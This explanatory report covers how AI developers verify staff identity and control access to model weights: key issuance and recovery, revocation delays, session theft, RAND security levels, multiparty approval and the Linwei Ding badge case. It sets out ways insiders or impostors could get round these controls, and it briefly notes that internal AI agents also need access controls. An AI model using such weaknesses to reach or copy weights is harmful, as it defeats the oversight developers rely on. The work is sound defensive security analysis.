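OpenAI applicants must complete the account-security requirements before starting the identity check, so they register the key before anyone examines their ID. Federal employees have their identity checked first and receive their cards afterwards. Either order can work if the issuer confirms that the same person completed both steps.

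OpenAI's public instructions do not describe a step confirming that the person who passes the identity check owns the hardware key. Turning on Advanced Account Security signs the user out everywhere, and signing back in requires a passkey or security key. The person who passes the check is therefore probably using an account that was signed in to with one of its registered login keys. This is some evidence of a connection between the person and the hardware key, but it does not show ownership. A man could register his own key, sign in and ask a friend with a genuine passport to complete the check. The published steps would not catch this, though OpenAI may use unpublished signals to detect it.

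OpenAI could improve the evidence by asking the applicant to hold the hardware key in view during the identity check and touch it to sign a fresh challenge. The friend would then need to have the key during the check. He could still give it back afterwards, so this change would help more against remote impostors than against cooperating friends.

OpenAI also had to repeat some identity checks after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. An issuer can do this only if it knows which accounts depended on the faulty check, which is another reason to keep detailed enrolment records.

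For organisations, Persona verifies the business and OpenAI then judges whether it is eligible, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The organisation's own administrators choose which employees get access. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to know who its staff are and to give each of them a secure login.

In April, OpenAI said that organisations could attest that their *single sign-on*, the company login that opens several services, resisted phishing. This attestation is the organisation's promise, not key attestation. OpenAI's later onboarding instructions require single sign-on for Daybreak Red, but they do not mention phishing resistance or the April promise, and single sign-on by itself can rely on a password. It is unclear whether organisations may still attest or whether OpenAI now checks in another way.

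The published hardware rule is strictest for individuals, most of whom can reach only the lower tier. The rule can be looser for organisations because a company can manage its employees' devices and has contracts it does not want to lose. OpenAI also restricts its most specialised cyber model by default to approved network addresses when organisations use it through the API. But a developer that shared weights with a partner on similar terms would rely on the partner's identity proofing and key registration, and should inspect both before sending the weights.

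The hardware rule also has drawbacks. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that keys are expensive to ship and replace, that people with limited dexterity or vision may find them difficult to use, and that the rule excludes countries where they are hard to buy. It suggests software passkeys with secure synchronisation and continuous checks as a more convenient alternative. That may be reasonable for some users of a hosted model, but not for people with direct access to weights.

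### Recovery is a second issuance

Suppose someone phones the developer's help desk and claims to be an engineer there. He says that he is travelling, has lost his security key, and has to fix a failing training run tonight. He knows the engineer's employee number, date of birth and manager's name. If he is an impostor and the help-desk agent registers a new key for him, he can log in at AAL3 without forging a document or touching the real engineer's key.

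When the issuer replaces a lost key, it binds a new device to an existing identity. If it accepts weaker evidence than it did at enrolment, an attacker will claim to have lost a key instead of posing as a new employee. Temoshok and colleagues set the following minimum requirements.

| Account | What the person must provide to recover it |
|---|---|
| Never identity-proofed | One recovery code |
| Proofed, with logins up to AAL2 | Two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one code and a remaining authenticator, or repeated identity proofing |
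| Proofed at IAL1 or IAL2, with AAL3 login | The same as for AAL2 |
| Proofed at IAL3, with AAL3 login | A biometric that matches the sample from on-site enrolment; the issuer may also ask for the original documents |

A *saved recovery code* is a random secret of at least 64 bits that the engineer stores offline, for instance on paper. The issuer can instead send a code of at least six digits when she needs it, to an address she registered earlier. This code expires after ten minutes if sent by text or telephone, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if posted within the contiguous United States. The engineer can also name a trusted associate to receive a code for her.

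The table leaves a serious gap at IAL2. An engineer may need a protected hardware key to log in but only two codes to recover her account. An attacker who finds the printed code in her desk and can read her email would have both. Proofing at IAL3 closes this route because the issuer has her fingerprint or another biometric, which the attacker lacks. This may be a better reason to choose IAL3 than the initial document check, since an attacker can attempt recovery at any time during her employment.

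The standard also lets an issuer design its own recovery method, such as a conversation with an agent, if it bases the method on a documented risk analysis. A developer should not use this option to restore access to weights over the phone. Its help desk can instead tell every caller to come to the office, where someone will compare them with their enrolment record.

Temoshok and colleagues require the issuer to notify the account owner of every recovery. For an AAL3 account, the issuer must notify the owner both by post and electronically. The letter may help an investigation, but an impostor who recovered the account could copy the weights long before it arrived.

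OpenAI does not let its support staff decide whether to restore access, so that a caller cannot talk them into it. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, staff cannot reset the password, remove the setting, or add or remove sign-in methods to restore routine access. A user who has lost her sign-in methods enters one of her recovery keys, saved secrets that each work once, and OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours later. If she has lost the recovery keys too, she may lose the account permanently.

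Permanent loss is tolerable for a chat account but much less so for an employee's account. Employers need not risk it, because they can meet the employee. The 48-hour wait is worth copying because it gives the real holder time to object, provided she hears about the attempt and knows whom to tell.

However, anyone who finds a recovery key can start a recovery. OpenAI's instructions describe no new identity check at this point, and OpenAI says that starting a recovery does not by itself remove Trusted Access. Under the NIST rules, one saved code would be enough only for an account without identity proofing. OpenAI does not have to follow those rules, and its waiting period is an extra protection that the rules do not include. Even so, the person who recovers a Daybreak account could be someone other than the person whose ID Persona checked.

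OpenAI is stricter when a member turns off Advanced Account Security. OpenAI says this restores password login and recovery by email and text message. But the member can also lose her Daybreak approval, and to regain it she has to turn the setting back on, repeat the identity check and pass another review. An intruder who turned the setting off to keep control of her account could therefore lose the Daybreak access he wanted.

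Resetting a forgotten PIN needs similar care, because a thief who steals a smart card and gets its PIN reset has both factors. NIST therefore requires a biometric match before an agency returns a card with a new PIN. If the match fails, the cardholder must show another identity document and the agency must compare her face with the enrolment photograph. An unattended kiosk can reset a PIN only after a biometric match. A cardholder can reset the PIN from her own computer if the operator confirms her identity through a separate channel and the card itself matches her fingerprint.

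### Spare and lost keys

The best way to make account recovery safer is to reduce how often people need it. Temoshok and colleagues recommend encouraging every user to have at least two separate ways to log in. An engineer who loses her hardware key can then log in with a spare and register a replacement, so nobody has to decide whether she is who she claims to be.

Suppose 100 engineers each have a 3 per cent chance per year of losing any given key, and a replacement takes a week. With one key each, about three people a year would need recovery. With two keys each, someone would lose their second key while waiting to replace the first only about once in 290 years, if the losses were independent. The losses will not be independent, because people keep both keys in the same bag or lose both in the same burglary. An engineer who stores the spare in a safe at work would get closer to the calculated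 benefit.

Each spare is also another device that someone can steal. OpenAI's discounted bundle from Yubico contains a larger key that can serve as a backup and a small one meant to stay in a laptop, so a thief who took the laptop would also get the small key. People may take weeks to notice that a spare is missing, so a developer should ask them to show it from time to time.

The issuer has to treat a lost key as compromised, and a damaged one too, because someone might still extract its secret. Temoshok and colleagues allow the holder to report a loss with only one factor, such as a password. They explain that failing to invalidate a compromised key usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. An account should therefore be easy to lock and hard to unlock. A help desk can safely let a caller suspend an engineer's key as long as it does not let the same caller register another.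 A malicious caller could use this to interrupt the engineer's work, but that would not expose the weights.

A service can also suspend a key. If the engineer later finds it, she can log in with her spare and ask the issuer to reactivate it. For access to weights, replacing the key would be safer, because she cannot know who had it in the meantime.

Replacing a smart card may leave other credentials in place. Federal staff can use a PIV card to create a *derived credential*, an additional login stored on a phone or another device. Someone who borrows a card and knows its PIN could try to create one, so NIST tells agencies to attempt to promptly send the cardholder a notice that an attacker could not erase. The agency does not have to reissue every kind of derived credential when it replaces the card, so after a theft it should check when each one was created and cancel any that the cardholder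 does not recognise.

### Departures and the delay before revocation

When a federal employee leaves, her agency must terminate her card. It must also do so if a contractor no longer needs access, if vetting finds a cardholder ineligible, or if someone discovers that she enrolled under a fraudulent identity. NIST requires the agency to:

- collect and destroy the card, if possible;
- revoke its certificates if it cannot collect the card;
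- update the databases that show which cards are valid;
- invalidate every credential derived from the card.

If the agency cannot collect the card, it has up to 18 hours after notification to complete the normal procedure. The same limit applies to a lost or stolen card. Revocation is difficult partly because many separate systems accept a PIV card, and notice that the card's certificate is no longer valid has to reach each of them. NIST acknowledges that 18 hours is sometimes too long and recommends emergency procedures for those cases.

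Revoking a passkey can be quicker, because a service only has to remove the public key from the engineer's account. But the engineer may have registered her security key separately with several sites and servers, and it will still work on any that the developer misses. A single login service for all the systems that hold weights makes this mistake less likely.

Removing a public key prevents new logins but may not close a session that is already open. The longest time for which a thief could have access is roughly

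*d* + *r* + *s*,

where *d* is the time before someone reports the loss, *r* is the time the issuer takes to revoke the key, and *s* is the time a session can continue afterwards. Suppose that a thief who knows the PIN takes a key at night and the engineer reports it ten hours later. With NIST's 18-hour limit for revocation and its 12-hour limit for an AAL3 session, he could have access for 40 hours. At one gigabit per second, he would need a little over two hours to copy a terabyte of data.

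A developer can do little to shorten the first ten hours except encourage people to report losses without fear of punishment. It can reduce the other 30 hours to a few minutes by removing the key from its login service and ending every open session at the same time.

Revoking access for a planned departure should involve no delay, because the developer knows the date in advance. It can end the engineer's sessions and revoke all her keys at a fixed time, whether or not she has handed them in. Dismissals are riskier because she may learn of the decision before the IT department does, so her manager should arrange for the revocation to take effect before the dismissal meeting begins.

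## How a credential opens access to weights

After the engineer logs in with her security key, the developer's systems must still check whether her session is allowed to access the model weights. This last step is called authorisation.

### From login to the weights

Suppose the engineer wants to test a new way of training an existing model further. A careful developer might handle her request in seven steps.

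1. She logs in with her security key. The login service checks the signature and gives her browser a *session token*, a secret string that stands in for the login.
2. Her browser sends the token with each later request. The server uses it to find her account, without contacting the key again.
3. The server checks her role. Under *role-based access control*, permissions belong to roles such as "training researcher", and each account has only the permissions of its roles.
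4. She asks for a *time-limited grant*, which covers one model and one kind of work and expires after, say, four hours.
5. A colleague reviews the request and approves it with his own key.
6. She submits her job to a restricted interface, which runs it on the weights and returns the results but not the file.
7. The system logs the account, the time, the job and the approver.

This sequence combines several recommended measures, and real systems may arrange them differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safeguards for general-purpose AI, suggests role-based access control for weights. The time limits come from RAND's 2024 report. Under its level 3 benchmark, nobody has persistent access, and people must renew their permissions periodically.

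Time limits help with a common weakness of role-based access, which is that people keep permissions they no longer need. An engineer who changes teams asks for the permissions her new work requires, but she has no reason to ask anyone to remove the old ones. If permissions expire by default, an engineer who forgets about them may have to renew one she still uses, but she won't leave old access open.

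### Where the hardware key stops mattering

The engineer uses her key only in the first step. After that, the server accepts anyone who sends a valid token. If malware copies the token from her laptop, an attacker can use it on his own computer until it expires, without her key or PIN. The login record will look normal because she logged in herself.

At level 2, RAND limits how much a thief could copy during an open session by requiring staff to use a hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any action they take more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after last using the key. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 7.5 gigabytes in 60 seconds, compared with 5.4 terabytes in the 12 hours that NIST allows for an AAL3 session. The server has to enforce the limit throughout a transfer, because otherwise a download that begins in the first minute could continue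 until it has copied the whole file.

Frequent key use protects less against malware that stays on the engineer's laptop and waits for her next touch. An engineer who touches her key a hundred times a day is also unlikely to question one extra request.

A developer can also tie the session to the laptop. The laptop's security chip holds a private key and signs each request, so a copied token fails on any other machine. RAND's level 2 requires staff to connect from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it, which also hinders the use of a copied token, but less effectively.

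Some programs access weights without a human login, through a *service account* that belongs to the program instead of a person. For example, the servers that answer customers' questions must load the weights whenever they restart, even when nobody is there to touch a security key. The program identifies itself with a stored secret or with a statement from the cloud platform about which program is running. An attacker who steals the secret or alters the program can reach the weights without impersonating an employee.

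*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for credentials held by AI agents, grades credentials of this kind on a four-step scale of its own, separate from NIST's levels:

- AL0 covers keys kept in ordinary software.
- AL1 covers keys in a platform's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud platform's identity statement alone.
- AL2 requires dedicated secure hardware for the keys.
- AL3 also requires a protected environment that isolates the agent's code and measures the software running it.

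The design covers agents' credentials in general, not weights specifically. On its scale of credential strength, though, a program that loads weights using only a cloud identity has a weak credential, even if every engineer at the company carries a hardware key.

People who can edit such a program could also use it to obtain the weights. RAND therefore treats a change as a sensitive interaction if it is made to any code that can access the weights, or to any code or settings that affect the system's security. A developer that counts only the accounts with permission to open the file will underestimate how many people could obtain the weights.

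Extra copies of the weights are a further problem. Training saves intermediate versions, researchers duplicate models for experiments, and backups duplicate both. RAND warns that someone can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is comprehensively protected. At level 2, RAND accepts that researchers may copy weights to other servers, but the developer must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. From level 3, staff cannot freely make more copies.

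Encryption makes a stolen backup useless without the decryption key, and level 2 requires authentication before anyone can use that key. However, the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that computer may be able to read them from memory.

### RAND's measures for access

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the main measures that affect how staff access the weights.

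| Level | Location of the weights | How staff reach them | Checks on their actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly with standard cloud providers | Accounts in the relevant groups, with a password and usually a text message or app as second factor | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| 2 | Servers only, never laptops | Hardware key, over the internal network | Repeated key use; a log that nobody can edit |
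| 3 | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Restricted interfaces, with permissions that expire | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; security review before sensitive actions |
| 4 | Physically separate systems with hardware limits on output | Devices that pass an automatic check, and interface hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | At least 24 hours for others to review changes to the interface code |
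| 5 | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof hardware | In person, with few exceptions | Another trusted person always present; keys that nobody can recover |

At level 3, even authorised staff lose the ability to read the file directly. RAND offers three kinds of interface to replace it.

The first provides only functions that the security team has reviewed. One might accept text and return the model's answer, while others might let a trusted researcher train the model further without seeing its weights. The review has to consider repeated calls as well as single ones. If a function returns one weight per call, an engineer could rebuild the model by calling it for every position in the file.

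The second interface lets up to 100 people run any code but limits how much output leaves the server. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

RAND also suggests that perhaps 50 approved researchers could each have an account with a monthly quota of one gigabyte. A researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 1,000 months to copy a terabyte, while all 50 accounts together would need 20. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their stored size, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. On that assumption, the 50 accounts could take a useful copy in two months.

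The quota conflicts with another of RAND's examples, a total limit of 1 per cent of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, this limit is 10 gigabytes, which one researcher could exceed in 11 months. A developer should therefore calculate the limit for all accounts together. Quotas depend on identity proofing because someone with five accounts under different names gets five times the allowance.

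RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The case for them seems strongest while models are much larger than the results researchers need to take away. RAND says they may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

The third interface is an isolated computer in a controlled room. Up to 50 people may work freely with the weights there, as long as the computer has no network connection and nobody carries storage devices in or out. This gives researchers the most freedom, but it is expensive, and the developer has to search people for ever smaller devices.

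Even the 20 people who can make a full copy of the weights need separate permission to do so. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copying operation and specify the number of copies allowed. Every copy stays inside the access control system.

Level 4 relies less on software and less on trust in individuals. The developer keeps the weights in physically separate systems, and the hardware limits their total output to a small share of the weights each year, for example 5 per cent. Guards and digital systems must prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the weights without further approval. The 24-hour review guards against an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices and could otherwise propose a malicious change from one device and approve it from another overnight.

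At level 5, nobody may interact with the system alone. RAND also requires irrecoverable keys: if staff lose a password or security key that protects the weights, no help desk or backup procedure can restore access. An impostor therefore can't get in by claiming to have lost a key, but an accident could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping copies in separate locations under different keys, but each copy needs the same protection.

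Some of the necessary hardware is not ready. RAND's level 4 includes *confidential computing*, which decrypts the weights inside a protected part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. In 2024, the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. According to the 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, commercial products still exclude such attacks from their threat models. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas where the field needs progress, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth.

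### People and access in the SL5 draft

The draft standard places every system that needs direct access to protected weights in a *Weight Enclave*, a separate network inside a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there.

A stolen session is much less useful to an attacker under this design, because he can submit code but cannot explore the system or run his own commands. He would gain more by deceiving the reviewers or taking over the account that signs approved code, so the developer should protect that signing credential at least as carefully as the researchers' logins.

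The draft also restricts physical access to secure zones. *Custodians*, who hold the highest of its five sensitivity levels, may enter without an escort. A custodian must accompany everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level, and the developer must log what these visitors do. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Entrances have two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Thiergart and colleagues write that these entrances prevent people from sharing credentials, which seems too strong. The sensors can stop two people from entering on one credential, but if the factors are a card and a PIN, one person could lend both to another. A biometric check at the door would make this harder.

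For vetting, all staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews the person and their references. Obligations increase with sensitivity:

- Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs.
- Staff at the fourth must also give notice of travel.
- Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

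The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months for custodians. RAND's level 3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. The newer draft therefore requires less frequent screening, but it adds intensive monitoring between screenings. Monitoring is more important than repeated screening because a bribe or threat can come at any time.

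The draft is much less specific about how people prove their identity. Its section on identification and authentication covers only AI chips, which must prove cryptographically what they are and which firmware they run. It sets no identity assurance level for staff. This omission doesn't exempt developers from proofing, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others to existing high-security standards. But a company could build a compliant enclave before anyone has decided how thoroughly to check the custodians' identities.

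The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, developers will probably reach security level 5 only after AI systems can automate AI research. Until they do, they will have to protect some very valuable weights with weaker measures.

### Requiring two people

*Multiparty authorisation* requires two or more people to approve an action before it goes ahead. RAND applies it to changes in sensitive code and to copying the weights. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise its use for commands that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys that protect them, and they require a custodian to be one of the approvers for operations on weights.

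Suppose 30 people can approve an operation, and an attacker again has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of compromising each of them. With *n* holders and probability *p*, the chance of compromising at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Approvals required | Chance that the attacker can supply them |
|---|---|
| One | 26 per cent |
| Two | 3.6 per cent |
| Three | 0.3 per cent |

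Requiring a second approval cuts the risk by about six-sevenths. If only five of the 30 are custodians and one of them must take part, the risk falls further, to about 1.2 per cent. A third approval would reduce the risk even more, but staff would wait longer, and urgent work might stop when people are ill or travelling.

These figures assume that compromises are independent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of an attack that compromises everyone at once, such as a flaw in the shared login service, the risk with two approvals rises from 3.6 to about 4.6 per cent. A third approval would hardly help against that attack, or against an administrator who can register new keys for other employees, because he could create all the approvals himself. The developer should therefore require two people to approve changes to keys and roles too.

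Independence also requires the 30 accounts to belong to 30 different people. If one person has obtained two accounts under different names, the chance of success for an outside attacker who compromises people at random rises only slightly, to about 4.2 per cent. But if that person is the attacker, he can approve his own request, so the second approval provides no protection. A group that has already placed one worker under a false name has an obvious reason to try this.

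Identity proofing must therefore establish that each approver is a real person and that no two approvers are the same person. Checking each passport separately could miss a duplicate if one passport is fraudulent. The issuer can compare everyone's fingerprints or faces with everyone else's, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 people. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is less than 5 per cent, and staff could easily investigate one.

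The software that enforces the rule also needs protection. RAND warns about features that let someone force a change through, and about files that people can edit directly, outside the approval system. Instead of a software workflow, the draft standard allows a *cryptographic split* of the secret that decrypts the weights.

One well-known method treats the secret as the point where a random straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder receives one other point on the line. One point alone is useless because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two points determine the line and reveal the secret. An attacker who takes over the approval software still needs two people's points. But someone with two accounts would have two points, and malware on the computer that combines the points could copy the secret.

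An approver who receives dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, and then a single compromised colleague can get a harmful request approved. Multiparty authorisation is therefore best reserved for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying the weights, changing the interface or adding an approver. The approval screen should show exactly what will happen, including the model, the destination and the amount of data.

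### What developers disclose about their own staff

RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft are recommendations. Public descriptions of what developers actually do are much thinner.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind addresses severe risks from advanced AI. For access to weights, it lists verified identities, enforced security keys, least privilege (giving each person only the access their work needs) and a team that supervises access. The wording mixes current practice with what a developer ought to do, so the paper is weaker evidence of actual practice than an audit would be.

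Shah and colleagues also aim to reduce the number of people who can access weights on their own. They say this requires interfaces that support ordinary machine learning work, which the developer can then make more secure. RAND reached much the same conclusion. This agreement suggests that tighter access depends in practice on convenient tools, since researchers will press for exceptions if the restricted interface is too awkward.

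Shah and colleagues do not specify a proofing level, so "verified identity" could mean anything from the document check that every US employer makes to a supervised biometric enrolment at IAL3. Requiring security keys leaves the same ambiguity, because a developer can enforce them at every login and still replace a lost one after just a phone call.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a fuller list of controls, but for a lab it describes as part of a hazard analysis, so the list is not a developer's disclosure. The lab uses hardware security keys, short sessions for privileged accounts, multiparty access to especially sensitive assets, and limits on how fast employees' devices can send data out. It aims to resist criminals and unsophisticated insiders, and its threat model excludes states and sophisticated insiders. Its controls have to cover AI models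 as well as people, because its internal coding agents can access some internal systems and the deployed model sometimes gets access to relatively sensitive resources.

OpenAI's detailed rules for hardware keys apply to outside members of its cyber programme, so we can't infer from them how it controls its own staff's access to weights. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. This is evidence that the companies' security leaders take an interest in the standard, but not that either company follows it. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all its contents.

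Developers have a reason to keep some of this information private. RAND's level 4 benchmark recommends treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, and an attacker would want to know which employees can approve a copy. A developer's silence about such details is therefore weak evidence of poor security. But publishing a proofing level, a cap on the number of people with each kind of access, or a rule for replacing lost keys would help an attacker very little. It would also let outsiders compare developers and notice when one has strong keys but weak identity checks.

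### Outsiders who receive a copy

Developers sometimes share weights outside the company. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* lists safety testing, academic research and early access for business customers as typical reasons. Researchers usually get the weights through a *gated download*, where only accounts the developer has approved can fetch the files.

The developer can verify every applicant's identity at IAL3 and require a hardware key for the download to help ensure that the weights go to the approved researcher. Once she has downloaded the file, she can open it without the key, and cancelling her account doesn't delete her copy. The security of the weights then depends on her laptop, her university's backups and everyone with access to either.

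In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. By 8 March, the press was reporting that the weights had leaked online. Better identity proofing would not necessarily have prevented the leak, because an approved researcher with a genuine identity can pass on a file as easily as an impostor can.

A list of approved names also doesn't identify the source of a leak. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* points out that tracing a leak becomes harder as more people get access. If 200 people downloaded identical files, a copy found online could have come from any of them. A developer could try to put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, but even a mark that survives later changes to the weights only helps after the leak.

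A developer can also let an outsider use the weights where they are stored instead of sending out a copy. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a scheme for giving cybersecurity defenders access to powerful models or their outputs. Applicants would go through identity and background checks, log in with hardware keys, and either renew their access regularly or lose it when a specific task ends. The developer could limit access to higher-risk models to secured terminals in controlled buildings. The proposal does not concern copies of weights, but a developer could use the same arrangement for a researcher who needs to study a model's internals, and end her access by closing the session.

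This arrangement limits what outside evaluators can do. Many tests only require asking the model questions through an API. Studying its internal workings may require more direct access, but under RAND's level 4 benchmark, third parties may never access the weights or the protected system that contains them. An evaluator would then have to use a restricted interface or ask the developer's staff to run the tests, which would make her less independent of the developer. An interface inspected by an independent expert would be a reasonable compromise, though it could not support every kind of research.

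The hardest case is a customer that needs the weights on site to run the model itself. For level 5, RAND proposes sealed hardware modules that store the weights, run the model and can train it further, but cannot output the weights. The developer could then give the customer a copy that the customer could not read or duplicate. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example, and it left open how such modules would exchange data fast enough to run a large model together.

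## When the user is not the holder

Someone else can end up using an engineer's access even if the developer has checked her identity in person, registered a secure key to the right account and restricted what her sessions may do. Careful issuance ties the key to the engineer on the day she receives it, but whether it stays tied to her depends on what she and other people do with it afterward.

Temoshok and colleagues write that AAL3, NIST's strongest login level, gives very high confidence that whoever logs in controls an authenticator bound to the account. This is a claim about a device, so it can be true even when the user is not the holder. They also write that a successful login gives reasonable assurance that the user is the same person who used the service before. That holds only if nobody has passed the device on, and they make the holder responsible for not sharing her secrets.

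### Five ways to separate them

A login record contains the key's signed reply, which is very hard to forge, and ordinary details that the server logs, such as the time, the network address and the laptop. The table covers both.

| Case | Does the login record differ from a legitimate one? | Who would know at the time? | Evidence that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder lends her key and PIN | The signature does not; the laptop, address or hour may | The holder and the borrower | Messages about the loan, camera footage, proof that she was elsewhere |
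| Someone steals the key and PIN | The signature does not; the laptop, address or hour may | The thief, and the holder once she misses the key | Her report of the loss, camera footage, proof that she was elsewhere |
| Someone forces the holder to act | Usually not at all | The holder and whoever is threatening her | Her testimony, threatening messages, requests outside her normal work |
| The holder logs in and another person works in the session | Not at all, because she did log in | Both of them if she agreed; perhaps only the intruder if she did not | On site, footage and witnesses; remotely, traces of remote-control software or unusual connections |
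| The holder leaves software to work in the session | Not at all, because she did log in | The holder, and often her team | The software's instructions and a list of its actions, if somebody kept them |

In all five cases the signature is valid and carries the usual flags for a touch and a PIN. An investigator can therefore learn little from it about who was at the keyboard. Suppose he has already established that either the engineer or someone with her key and PIN logged in. After he finds a new piece of evidence *E*, the odds that it was the engineer are

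prior odds × P(*E* | engineer) ÷ P(*E* | someone else).

A valid signature is equally likely whether the engineer or someone else used her key, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, but other records can change them. Suppose the odds that she used the key herself start at 99 to 1, and her badge opens the office door on 90 per cent of the days when she uses the key and 30 per cent of the days when someone else does. A badge record for the day in question would then raise the odds to 297 to 1. But if the other person has also borrowed her badge and always uses it, the record is slightly more likely when that person uses the key, so it should make the investigator slightly less confident that the engineer did.

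### Lending and theft

A hardware key is harder to share than a password because it can be in only one place at a time. An engineer who has lent hers cannot log in without a spare.

The loan can be very short, though, because the borrower needs the key only to log in. If the developer allows the full 12 hours of an AAL3 session, the borrower can keep working long after returning the key. A security officer who checked everyone's keys that afternoon would find each one with its proper holder.

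Lending a key also makes it easier to steal later. The borrower already knows the PIN, so unless the engineer has changed it, the borrower only needs to take the device.

Server records don't show whether a holder lent her key or had it stolen, because they don't record whether she agreed to its use. An engineer who lent her key and regrets it can claim it was stolen, and one whose key was stolen may not be believed. A theft report is more credible if she made it before anyone noticed the misuse than if she made it after investigators called. But if the thief returned the key overnight, an honest holder would have had no reason to report it missing.

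### Coercion

A coerced engineer may request access herself, with her own PIN and laptop, during normal working hours. She is then technically both holder and user, but someone else has made the decision, and a developer that sees her name on the request will assume she chose to make it.

AAL3 requires an explicit response, which NIST calls *authentication intent*, at each login. The response shows only that somebody deliberately operated the authenticator, which a person acting under threat would also do.

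Unlike a coerced engineer, one who takes a bribe chooses to help, and she remains the user of her own key. But the person who paid her may later threaten to expose her unless she does more. From then on she is acting under coercion, though the login records look the same.

### Another person in the session

On site, the user may differ from the holder for ordinary reasons. An engineer might log in and let a teammate whose permission has expired run a job, or a colleague might sit down at a computer she left unlocked. In both cases the user is physically there, so cameras, door records or people nearby may provide evidence of who it was.

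Remote use leaves less evidence that the user is not the holder. When Americans hosted employers' laptops for North Korean workers, each company saw the expected laptop at the expected address. Tying a session to one laptop stops a thief who has copied the session token, but it doesn't prevent this kind of remote use, because the commands come from that laptop.

Malware can produce the same result without the engineer's knowledge. An intruder may send commands through her session while she is working in it, and the log will record both sets of commands under her name. Investigators would then have to go through the commands one at a time to work out who sent each, and many of the intruder's may look like normal work.

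### The badge in *United States v. Linwei Ding*

The clearest case of lending at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding's building badge. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and secretly took leading roles at two Chinese companies. His job authorised him to see confidential material about the data centres. The trade secrets covered chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights or a stolen security key.

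Google required employees to scan a badge at the front entrance of its buildings. The indictment alleges that another employee scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. This employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as if he was working from his office. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors said at the trial that the employee was one of Ding's former interns.

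Google had a system that might have caught this. It kept badge scans, network addresses and login records in one database, and was meant to alert the security team if an employee's account connected from a place that did not match a badge scan. Such a system misses a borrowed badge if the absent employee does not connect, or if the company misjudges where he is connecting from. The indictment does not say that the system exposed the scans.

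It describes a slower discovery, beginning on 2 December, when Google detected that Ding had uploaded more files from China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. The third alleged scan took place the same day, so he was apparently answering questions from abroad while door records showed him in the office.

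On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Its investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance and saw the other employee scanning Ding's badge. The last scan had been three weeks earlier. Ding had already resigned and, according to the indictment, had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

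Investigators discovered the scans because the entrance had a camera and they had a separate reason to review the footage. A developer would often have no footage of someone using a borrowed security key, since the borrower could use it at home.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He rejected the espionage counts because the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

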